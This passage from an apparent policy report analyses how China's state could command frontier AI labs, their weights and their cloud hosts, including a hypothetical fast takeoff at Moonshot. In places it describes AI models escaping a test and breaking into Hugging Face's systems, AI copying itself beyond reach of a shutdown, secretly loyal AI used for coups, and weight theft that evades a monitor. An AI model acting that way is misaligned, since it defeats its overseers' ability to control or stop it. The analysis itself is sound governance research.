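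Other scholars think foreigners overstate Article 7. Jeremy Daum, who runs a website that translates Chinese laws, argued in 2024 that the article may never have been meant to make people actively help gather information. It has no enforcement mechanism of its own, because the law penalizes obstructing intelligence work, not failing to help. The phrase "according to law" also makes it subject to limits in other laws, such as those on personal data. Under Article 11, the information agencies should collect concerns foreign-linked threats to China. Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, likewise wrote that intelligence work under the law must be defensive.

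The drafting history doesn't settle the argument. A May 2017 draft named enterprises among those who had to help, while the final text mentions only organizations and citizens. Tanner takes this as a sign that the drafters had to soften the law. Carlsson (2025), in the Swedish analysis *Kinas underrättelselag*, thinks they chose the broader word to cover every kind of organization. A company is an organization in the ordinary sense, so Alibaba and Moonshot have to help on either reading.

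The focus on foreign threats wouldn't protect a leading lab much either, because foreign spies would want its weights and it might have foreign investors or computers abroad. An agency could easily say it was copying the weights to protect them.

Daum's reading of the text is probably the better one, but he agrees that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from a security agency. Carlsson attributes this to basic power relations and custom rather than any statute, and says the 2017 law mostly confirmed what was already happening. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, from Canada's intelligence service, also treats the law as largely putting existing practice into writing. A lab would therefore be little safer if China repealed Article 7.

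The disagreement matters more if the state wants to direct a lab's work than if it wants to copy the lab's weights. An agency could plausibly use Article 14 to make a lab run its best model on an intelligence task, such as finding flaws in foreign software. Treating the lab's whole research program as intelligence work would be hard to justify.

### Mobilization in a crisis

The National Defense Mobilization Law comes closest to giving the state full command over a lab. China's legislature revised it on August 28, 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1. It has 14 chapters and 82 articles, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

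Once the state had decided to mobilize, the original 2010 law already let it requisition civilian facilities, sites and materials, which owners had to hand over in return for compensation. It could also call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for support work. Applied to a lab and its host, these powers would give the state the data center, the weights stored there and the engineers who know how to use them, whereas an order under the data laws gets it only a copy of the weights.

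The revision puts more emphasis on technology. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), by a Polish research institute, finds that it greatly increases the state's ability to mobilize resources quickly, including technological and digital ones, without fundamentally changing the system. The draft that lawmakers discussed in August also clarified how officials may collect, use and protect data for mobilization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* describes the aim as making civilian technological infrastructure a dependable base for military operations. A large AI cluster would be an obvious candidate for this kind of use.

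The new law requires grounds for mobilization but defines them broadly. *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), by Datenna, a company that analyzes Chinese industry, notes that the state may mobilize against threats to its "development interests" as well as to its territory and security. Leaders who feared that an American lab was about to take an irreversible lead could argue that this threatened China's development. They could make the same argument about a private Chinese lab that had a large lead and refused to cooperate.

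OSW adds that the revision gives the Communist Party and Xi Jinping a stronger direct role and in effect removes state bodies from the decision. That could speed up mobilization, which would help in a takeoff lasting weeks.

Mobilization would still be a drastic step that other governments would probably notice and might take as preparation for war, especially over Taiwan. *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, calls the law a safeguard for peace and dismisses foreign worries about it. But officials who wanted one lab's weights would have good reason to try a quiet request first.

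### Export licenses and rules for public AI services

China's commerce ministry also keeps a catalog of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. In August 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including systems that make personalized content recommendations. Most observers thought the ministry was trying to stop ByteDance from selling TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer, a sale the Trump administration was demanding.

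An exporter of restricted technology needs approval before starting serious negotiations and a license before completing the transfer. The rules cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so they could apply if a lab sold its unreleased weights to a foreign company, provided that the catalog covers the technology. The catalog's AI entries, which include speech recognition and personalized recommendations, are fairly narrow, so it is debatable whether they cover a language model.

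Publishing weights for anyone to download fits these rules even less well. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek do it regularly, and none has publicly said that it needed an export license. If officials decided that the best models were too valuable to give away, they could change the catalog or ask the labs to stop. Either step would keep the weights in China, where more of the state's other powers apply, but would not give the state possession of them.

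The generative AI rules deal with what models tell the Chinese public. The government wrote them quickly after ChatGPT appeared, revised them heavily and put them into effect on August 15, 2023, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). A company that offers a chatbot has to do several things:

- It has to keep the chatbot from producing banned content and uphold "core socialist values".
- If the model produces illegal content anyway, the company has to stop it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the problem.
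- If the service could influence public opinion, the company has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithms.
- During an inspection, it has to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, and give officials technical help.

This power is narrow, but it lets officials make a lab retrain a model, and they use it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the internet regulator was testing models from companies including Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba, mostly to see how they answered politically sensitive questions. The labs had to adjust their models until the answers were acceptable. The regulator dealt with the companies that offered the models and didn't need to go through their cloud hosts.

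The rules don't apply to research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. They wouldn't cover a lab that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research, even if that model were far more important than any chatbot.

### The AI law still in preparation

China has no general AI law as of late 2026. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work toward one. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described a July plan to speed up legislation. On July 31, a spokesman for the state planning agency also promised to move faster on the law and to balance development with safety.

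Meanwhile, lawmakers have added AI provisions to existing laws. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported the change that became Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring, but gives officials no new power over a particular lab. The amendment also raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, as summarized in the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), and these changes may matter more to companies.

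The legislature passed several laws at its session that ended on November 6, but no AI law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). It did approve an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. In *2026*, a post on a translation blog, Cowhig (2026) expects lawmakers to discuss a draft AI law in 2027 and pass it that year or the next.

Legal scholars have written their own drafts, which have no official standing. On November 7 a group at Zhejiang University released the second version of its proposal, which deals with AI agents. Users would have to be able to set an agent's task, powers and time limit, and could suspend or cancel them. The agent couldn't widen its own powers by reinterpreting the task. An agent asked only to compare two restaurants' prices, for example, couldn't order the meal. China's standards agency began work in July on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

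These proposals would regulate the relationship between an agent and its user. A law that let officials pause a dangerous training run or inspect an unreleased model would matter far more to the labs. But it might not change much in practice, because officials can already summon a lab's managers and ask for a pause or an inspection.

### Party committees, golden shares and summonses

Officials often get what they want without using a formal legal power. One way is through the Communist Party's organization inside companies. The Party's charter calls for a branch wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide what the branch needs for its activities. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have Party committees.

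A Party committee's power depends on who owns the company. In a state enterprise, it considers major decisions before the board does. China Telecom's Party committee could therefore decide how to treat a lab that used its cloud. In a private company, the committee is supposed to promote the Party's policies and make sure the company obeys the law, but it has no legal right to overrule the board. Its members are mostly ordinary employees, and some committees do little more than hold meetings.

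Even so, the Party can discipline its own members, including any who hold senior jobs at a host or lab. An engineer with access to customers' disks might get a request through the Party without the chief executive knowing. There is no public evidence that this has happened at a cloud company.

The state also gains influence through golden shares, which are small stakes, often about 1%, that carry special rights. In 2021 a company linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and got one of its three board seats. In January 2023 a state investor took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou and a board seat. Press reports later that year described a similar stake in a Tencent media subsidiary.

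The state seems to take golden shares mainly to influence content. The subsidiaries involved ran news, video or other media businesses, where a state director can affect what millions of people see. No golden share is known to exist in Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Moonshot, MiniMax or Zhipu. A golden share in one of these companies would add little to the state's legal access to model weights, but the state's director could learn about the company's plans early and object before it carried them out.

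The state most often intervenes by calling managers in for a talk. The Cybersecurity Law authorizes this for security risks, and regulators in many other fields do it too. In April 2021, for example, the market regulator summoned 34 internet companies, including Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, and gave them a month to find and correct their own violations. Within days, many had published pledges to comply.

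Verbal guidance, like Beijing's advice against buying Nvidia chips, leaves no document that a company could challenge or show to a journalist. It can also be vague. Companies sometimes comply slowly, ask for exceptions or wait to see whether officials mean it.

In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told its American developers. China's industry ministry learned about the flaw from someone else about two weeks later, then suspended a cyber-threat partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The penalty was mild, but it signaled that the state expects to receive valuable technical information early. Alibaba's engineers might therefore report signs of a breakthrough if they noticed them on a customer's cluster.

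### How the state has acted

The table lists the best-known cases relevant to AI labs or their hosts. It excludes the disputed American claims about Alibaba and the military.

| Date | Target | What officials did | Whom they dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ant | Stopped its stock market listing | The company, its founder and the stock exchange |
| 2021 | Didi | Removed its app | The company and the app stores |
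| 2023 | ChatGPT | Stopped Chinese platforms from offering it | Tencent and Ant |
| 2025 | DeepSeek and other AI companies | Discouraged foreign travel | The companies and their staff |
| 2026 | Manus | Prohibited its sale to Meta | The companies and Manus's founders |

#### Ant and the internet companies

Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, was about to raise at least $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020, more than any company had ever raised in a listing. On October 24 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech criticizing Chinese financial regulators. On November 2 four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant withdrew its Hong Kong listing as well.

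Regulators had financial reasons to intervene. Ant arranged a huge number of loans but put up little of the money itself, so banks would have borne most of the losses. Still, many people concluded from the timing that regulators acted because Ma's speech had angered senior leaders. Both explanations are probably partly right.

In the wider campaign that followed, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021 for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. Regulators also made Ant reorganize under stricter financial supervision. In January 2023 Ma agreed to cut his voting power at Ant from more than 50% to about 6%. The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that regulators approved of this change but hadn't demanded it.

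The case shows that a founder's votes don't protect him from the state. It also suggests how Yan Junjie could lose control of MiniMax, where his shares carry ten votes each only while he stays on the board.

Speed matters just as much in an AI takeoff, and officials can stop a company much faster than they can make it do something new. They stopped Ant's listing ten days after the speech, but changing how Ant was run took more than two years. Ant was a financial company with a billion users, and a small lab might give in much sooner.

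Didi, a ride-hailing company, is a better example of the state working through intermediaries. It listed in New York on June 30, 2021, reportedly after the internet regulator had suggested that it wait. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Existing users could still call cars, but Didi couldn't sign up new ones through the app stores for a year and a half. The app stores complied because the order bound them, and a cloud host would probably comply with a similar order.

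#### Travel limits on AI researchers

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities, through guidance rather than a published ban, were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage over Beijing, as some in China think it did with Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018.

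The Information reported soon afterward that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel, and that its parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. It isn't clear how much of this the government ordered, since a company with valuable secrets might restrict travel for its own reasons.

The limits apply to people rather than machines. A copy of a lab's weights soon goes out of date without the lab's researchers, who are easier to direct if they can't leave. The state imposed these limits through the researchers' employer, without involving any cloud host.

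#### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that does tasks such as research and programming. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the rules on exports, technology transfer and investment abroad. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called Manus's two main founders to a meeting in Beijing and told them not to leave the country. In April the state planning agency announced the government had prohibited the purchase under its foreign investment rules and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta had said the deal was legal.

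Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore, because its founders were Chinese citizens who visited China. The location of its servers hardly mattered. The state wanted to keep technology and people from going to an American company. It wasn't trying to obtain frontier weights, since Manus mainly built its agent on other companies' models.

The outcome suggests that a lab may not be able to escape its Chinese hosts by moving abroad. Officials blocked the sale of Manus, and reportedly kept two founders in the country, even though the company was far less important than a lab with a takeoff lead would be. But they used these powers to prevent a transfer, and there is no sign that they told Manus what to build.

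#### Claims that Alibaba helps the military

The most direct allegation about a host is in a White House memo that the Financial Times reported on in November 2025. According to the memo, Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets and gave the government and military access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records. Alibaba employees also allegedly passed on knowledge of previously unknown software flaws.

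Alibaba said the claims were completely false, and the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected them. The newspaper couldn't verify the memo, and the White House didn't publish the underlying intelligence. Alibaba also disputes its place on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military, and says it has no part in Beijing's policy of combining civilian and military technology.

Neither side is neutral, since the White House was trying to limit the sale of American technology to China and Alibaba had customers and investors to reassure. If Alibaba had helped an intelligence agency, Chinese law would probably have forbidden it to say so. Its denial is therefore weaker evidence than a denial from a company free to admit such help, though this doesn't show that the accusation is true.

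If the memo is right, the state has used a cloud host to get information about the host's customers, which would count as observing and perhaps copying. The reported claims don't include Alibaba handing over a lab's weights, changing a customer's model or stopping a training run.

### Has the state used a cloud host to reach a lab's model?

The closest known precedent for blocking a model involved ChatGPT. In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant not to offer access to it, either directly or through other companies. Tencent suspended several third-party services that had offered it on WeChat, its messaging app. Officials couldn't give OpenAI orders, so they instructed Chinese companies whose platforms could provide access to ChatGPT. They have less need to go through other companies with Moonshot or Zhipu, because those labs' managers are in Beijing and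 officials can order them directly.

The closest parallel for handing over data is Apple's iCloud. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a service run by a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The New York Times reported in 2021 that this let Chinese authorities demand data from the Guizhou company instead of Apple, whose lawyers had worried about American legal limits on such disclosures. The newspaper found no evidence that the authorities had obtained the data, and Apple said it still controlled the encryption keys. The arrangement shows that moving data to a new host can give the state a legal way to demand it, even when the data's owner stays the same.

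No case involving a lab's weights is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one. The lab might never notice that its weights had been copied, the host's staff would have to keep the request secret, and perhaps only five or ten people would know. Even in the United States, where the press is much freer, the PRISM program for collecting data from internet companies stayed secret from its start in 2007 until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

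Blocking a lab's access would be harder to hide than copying its files. If a host cut off a large lab, the lab's service would slow down or fail, its engineers would talk and its investors would ask questions. Orders that affect many people at Chinese companies tend to leak, as the guidance on Nvidia chips and on travel did. So it is fairly unlikely that officials have made a major cloud provider cut off a leading lab, but much less certain that they have never made one copy a file.

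Officials may also have had no reason to copy weights so far, since the labs publish most of their best models. If a lab had an unreleased model far ahead of the world's best, officials who wanted to direct its research would probably start with its founder, as they did with Ant and Manus. They would need the founder to instruct the researchers, since Alibaba can only hand over the lab's files.

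## Who would command a lead in a fast takeoff

In 2026, a cloud provider that copied a lab's unreleased model would still need researchers like the lab's to improve it. In a fast takeoff, the model would do much of that work, so anyone with the weights and enough chips could continue much of the research without the lab's staff. The evidence on who would then command the lead consists of theory, written scenarios and Chinese officials' publications on the subject.

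### Why chips would matter more

In the standard account, the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project gets a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the next project. If rivals are months behind and the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. Bostrom also expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and to use spying, theft or force against foreign projects.

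*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff scenario in which a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, trains a model that codes better than any human. The lab uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Yet its progress on algorithms speeds up only fourfold, partly because the lab still has to test new ideas in experiments, which take time and chips. Once AI can supply almost unlimited labor, computing power is one of the main things that remain scarce.

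A fast takeoff makes a host's power to withhold chips more valuable. A lab working at three times its rivals' pace extends its lead by two months every month. If its host stops the machines for a month, the lead shrinks by one month instead, leaving it three months shorter than it would have been. At ten times the rivals' pace, the difference would be ten months.

A stolen copy would also go out of date faster. After a month, a lab still working at triple speed would be three months of ordinary research ahead of the copy. To keep up, the thief would need enough chips to do research at the same pace, and a large cloud company may well have more chips than its customer.

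*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, but AI could replace many of these people, and leaders could make the AI loyal only to themselves. Someone could also make the AI secretly loyal to them, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use. The report considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to attempt a coup. It doesn't list cloud companies as a separate group, but Alibaba's chief executive runs both a cloud and a frontier AI project.

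Early in a takeoff, anyone who seized a lab's project would still need the lab's staff to run it. Six months later, the model might be able to explain the code to the new owner better than any of them could. Refusing to work would therefore give the staff less leverage as the takeoff went on. The model might also refuse to work for a new owner, but whoever held the weights could probably retrain it.

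Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself. Others doubt that a lead in AI would be so decisive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that nuclear security specialists have trouble believing superintelligence would let China disable America's nuclear forces. Even if they're right, hosts and governments could still fight over a smaller lead, such as one that gave its owner the world's best hacking tools.

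### China in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese state takes command of its labs while they are still behind. China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but in mid-2026 he decides that the country can't ignore the race. The takeover then goes roughly like this:

1. The state makes the labs share their ideas. The leading one is a fictional company called DeepCent.
2. By the end of 2026, the labs are sharing weights and dividing work among their data centers. One site might pre-train a model while another runs experiments.
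3. The state builds a huge, secure data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with housing for the researchers, and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips.
4. By February 2027, the site has 40% of China's AI computing power, equal to 2 million H100s. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and DeepCent prepares to use it to speed up its own research.

A chart in the web version of *AI 2027* shows the site's share reaching 70% by the end of 2027.

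The labs' existing data centers matter mainly in the second step. After that, the state provides the main site, so Alibaba and Tencent have much less chance to bargain or delay. The scenario assumes that rival companies would hand over their secrets and many of their chips within about a year. About half of China's AI computing power stays outside the project at first, because companies need it for work such as recommending videos or it is scattered among many small clusters.

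The table compares the scenario's figures for the year to mid-2026 with the closest available figures for 2026. Chip quantities are in H100 equivalents.

| | *AI 2027* | Actual, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the world's AI computing power | 12% | About 10% |
| Chinese models' lag behind American ones | About 6 months | About 8 months |
| Huawei's yearly output | 800,000 | 880,000 |
| Legal imports | 250,000 | About 100,000, mostly in one quarter |
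| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | Uncertain; hundreds of thousands of chips over several years |
| Organization of the labs | Merging under the state | Separate, competing companies |

The scenario has been fairly accurate about China's resources but so far wrong about its politics. DeepSeek's founder still controls his company, and Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax still compete with one another. No site like the one the scenario places at Tianwan has been publicly identified, and Moonshot's reported cluster at Alibaba is a hundredth the size of that site.

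Beijing could still merge the labs later. AI 2027 acknowledges that it will be wrong about many things, and gives 2027 as only the most likely year for its forecast, with median estimates somewhat later. But Chinese labs were short of chips and trailed American ones throughout 2026, and this didn't lead Beijing to merge them.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many of the first Chinese reports on the scenario left out China, DeepCent and the US-China race, so many Chinese readers may not know about this part of it.

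*AI 2027* predicts less state control in the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the American government pushes its AI companies into a role like that of defense contractors, without fully nationalizing them. Beijing could do the same. It changed how Ant was run without buying the company, and a lab's founder would know that.

### Keeping a breakthrough secret

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, explores a milder form of state takeover. It describes three scenarios in which Zhipu has built a model, GLM 6, that is as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In the first, Zhipu publishes the weights as usual. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get access first. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself and lets Zhipu publish a weakened one.

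The third scenario comes closest to describing a channel of command. Officials summon Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie, agree on a contract with him, and help "persuade" other labs to sign over computing power in China and Southeast Asia to Zhipu. Zhipu's researchers must pass strict vetting and give up their passports before working on government projects.

Four of the newsletter's staff gave this scenario odds of 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Jordan Schneider, its editor, chose 15%, partly because he thinks Xi Jinping learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on for such breakthroughs. Irene Zhang, who chose 45%, pointed to China's history of secret weapons projects. She added that nobody outside China knows how much AI computing power the country has, so a model would be easy to hide. But China has only a small circle of top AI researchers, so she expects officials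 to absorb part of Zhipu instead of building a secret lab from scratch.

These are informed guesses about a hacking model, and a takeoff could raise the odds because there would be much more to gain. In both ChinaTalk's third scenario and *AI 2027*, the state gives one lab more computing power than it could get on its own. An ordinary host might be unable to do this.

### If Moonshot made the breakthrough

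Suppose that in early 2027 Moonshot trains a successor to Kimi K3, finds that the model triples the pace of the company's research, and decides not to release it. Moonshot rents about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, as Bloomberg reported, and some computing power overseas.

Moonshot usually publishes its weights, but it would have a strong reason to withhold these, and officials might insist on it. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

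Moonshot would also have to catch up with American labs first. If they were eight months ahead and kept to their old pace, Moonshot would catch up after four months and be four months ahead after half a year. If AI doubled their pace too, Moonshot would still be two months behind after half a year. American labs also use AI in their research, so Moonshot might never take the lead. The rest of this example assumes that Moonshot has found a method its rivals lack and that they keep to their old pace.

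#### The first day

On the first day, only the founder, Yang Zhilin, and his team can direct the model, because hardly anyone else knows what it can do. If the model is the same size as K3, they can copy its 5.4 terabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second to a disk in their own office in about an hour and a half. They can also encrypt the checkpoints stored at Alibaba.

Alibaba holds the weights but probably doesn't know how valuable they are. It might notice a change in how Moonshot uses its chips, because thousands of AI agents doing research generate text constantly, as a popular chatbot does, but little of it leaves the data center. An engineer might find this odd, although some ordinary training looks similar.

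Chinese ministries would probably know even less, because the rules don't require a lab to report a model it uses only for its own research. ChinaTalk says that labs regularly talk to regulators informally, but Yang could decide what to tell them. The US government would have to rely on its spies.

#### The first month

Moonshot does three months of research in the first month and wants more chips. It can afford them, but few companies could supply another 20,000 good ones, so Yang would probably ask Alibaba. Alibaba could guess from the request alone that something important had happened.

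Alibaba would then have a lot of bargaining power. In return for the chips, it could ask for more shares, a board seat or access to the new model for its Qwen team. It would have little reason to shut Moonshot down, because that would lower the value of its stake of about 20% and help the American labs catch up. Secretly copying the model would be illegal, but Alibaba might be more tempted to do it than when Moonshot published everything.

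Alibaba might also delay telling the government, because officials could take over the project or give Tencent and Huawei access to the model. But the industry ministry punished Alibaba Cloud in 2021 for being slow to report a software flaw, and it would surely take this delay much more seriously. Alibaba could plausibly stall for a few weeks, but after the government's crackdown on Ant, it's hard to imagine the company openly refusing an order.

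Once officials found out, they could summon Yang and give him orders directly. They wouldn't need Alibaba for that, but it could help them in several ways:

- **Checking his account.** Alibaba's usage records would show how many chips Moonshot was using and when, so it would be harder for Yang to hide a large project.
- **Copying in secret.** In *AI 2027*, spies steal a model from about 25 servers in under two hours, but an AI monitor notices the unusual traffic. Alibaba's engineers could copy a disk inside the building without sending anything over the connections that Moonshot watches. If the disk was encrypted, they would still need the keys.
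- **Preserving the model.** Yang could threaten to delete the weights. The threat would be much weaker if Alibaba had already saved a usable copy.
- **Stopping the work.** Alibaba could turn off the machines within minutes, even if Yang refused or was abroad.

This would make officials' orders to Yang more effective, because it would be harder for him to lie, stall or destroy the model, but none of it would let them choose the lab's next experiment.

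Washington's quickest option would be to cut off Moonshot's overseas computing power. If this halved the pace of Moonshot's research, as the lab estimates, that pace would fall from three times normal to one and a half times. Moonshot would then need more chips from Alibaba or the Chinese government, which would strengthen Beijing's hold over the lab.

American agencies could also try sabotage. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage, partly because the state has cut the Tianwan site's outside connections. A commercial cloud can't easily do that while serving the public, so officials would have a security reason to move Moonshot's work to a separate site.

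#### The first half-year

After six months, Beijing would almost certainly know about the model and would have made some arrangement with Yang, perhaps a contract, a golden share or a takeover of part of the lab. If leaders thought the model could decide a conflict with the United States, they might use the mobilization law.

Moonshot might now want 200,000 chips, ten times what it rented at the start. Alibaba might be unable to supply them, since only about 100,000 licensed H200s reached China in the autumn of 2026. The state could press Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei to give chips to the same project. Alibaba would then be one of several contractors and lose much of the bargaining power it had in the first month.

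The state's own data centers are too scattered to train one large model together, but they could run thousands of AI systems doing research, since that is inference, which can be split across sites. Each new site would need its own copy of the weights, though, so more people would have a chance to steal or misuse the model.

Officials would still need at least some of Moonshot's staff. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Liu believes everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Someone with his views might refuse to join a secret state project, or might join to stop an American company from winning. Liu also expects that within six months to a year, AI will write such programs as well as he can. If he's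 right, officials would soon need people like him much less.

### If it were MiniMax or Zhipu

The same breakthrough would give different people power at each lab.

| | Moonshot | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known host | Alibaba, reportedly for a key portion of its computing | Alibaba, for about a fifth of its purchases | Not public |
| Founders' control | Yang's share of the votes isn't public | Yan Junjie has 69% of most votes while he stays on the board | The founders' group held 33% before the listing and less now |
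| American pressure | Threat of a blacklist | No blacklist threat reported | Already on the Entity List |

Alibaba's director on MiniMax's board might hear about a breakthrough there at a board meeting, but Alibaba might have to infer one at Moonshot from how the lab used its chips. Hong Kong law also requires MiniMax to disclose information that could move its share price, but it exempts trade secrets that a company keeps confidential, so MiniMax could probably stay silent for a while.

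MiniMax's spending cap wouldn't limit it much at first. The company paid Alibaba about $38 million a quarter in the first half of 2026. At ten times that rate, it would reach its 2027 cap of $400 million in a little over three months. It would then need another shareholder vote, which Yan and his co-founder could win by themselves.

MiniMax also uses several hosts, which would make it harder for any one of them to stop its work, but easier for someone to copy its model. If four hosts each held the weights and each had an independent 10% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be:

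1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

MiniMax could reduce this risk by keeping the new model at one host, but that host could then stop all work on it.

Beijing could in principle get Zhipu's other shareholders to replace the board, but summoning Tang Jie would be quicker than waiting for a shareholder meeting. The Chinese chips Zhipu uses might let it run many AI researchers without Alibaba, but whoever owns those chips could have as much power over Zhipu as Alibaba has over Moonshot.

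The US government would have fewer new ways to pressure Zhipu because it has already blacklisted the company. It could stop American clouds from selling Zhipu's published models, but this would cut the lab's income without stopping research inside China.

### Would Beijing recognize a takeoff?

Until officials realize that a lab's internal model matters, its founder and cloud host can decide what to do with it. Specialists disagree about how seriously Chinese leaders take the possibility of a takeoff.

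Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, while Americans see each new result as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of work. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese policymakers largely think they can govern AI. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, finds China's AI community more interested in practical uses than in an intelligence explosion, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

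Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disagrees, calling AGI a top-priority project in the Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. He cites, among other examples, a Beijing institute for AGI founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another state-backed route to AGI, in which AI agents learn by interacting with the physical world. Both examples show that the state is interested in AGI, but neither involves the software-driven takeoff that would make a secret lab model so important.

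The evidence about the labs is stronger. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both describe AGI as their goal. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang Jie called AI that improves its own development a critical path to AGI and warned that people might find it harder to oversee. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but much less in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Zhipu or Moonshot would therefore probably recognize the start of a takeoff well before a ministry did.

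But officials have begun to discuss the possibility. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a recent government safety framework warned that AI might start to speed up its own progress. In July, the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The commentary described loss of control as a real risk but said people must not respond by refusing to develop AI.

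*Qiushi* itself went further on November 16, when it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI. A writer using the name Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and could even threaten human survival, Qing Yuan wrote. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

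The warning is one sentence in a long essay, much of which concerns poor countries' lack of computing power, slow international negotiations and American export controls. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Some Chinese scientists are more cautious. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first.

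*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing has alternated between controlling AI and promoting its growth, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are. A Chinese lead would probably push it toward control. Qing Yuan's proposals, which include technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, suggest what form that control might take. Cloud hosts can help with all three because they can see how labs use their chips and can turn the machines off.

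The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials would probably send the shutdown order to the cloud provider hosting the AI, since a lab that had lost control of its AI might not be able to shut it down itself. The order would work only if the AI hadn't already copied itself to machines that the provider couldn't reach.
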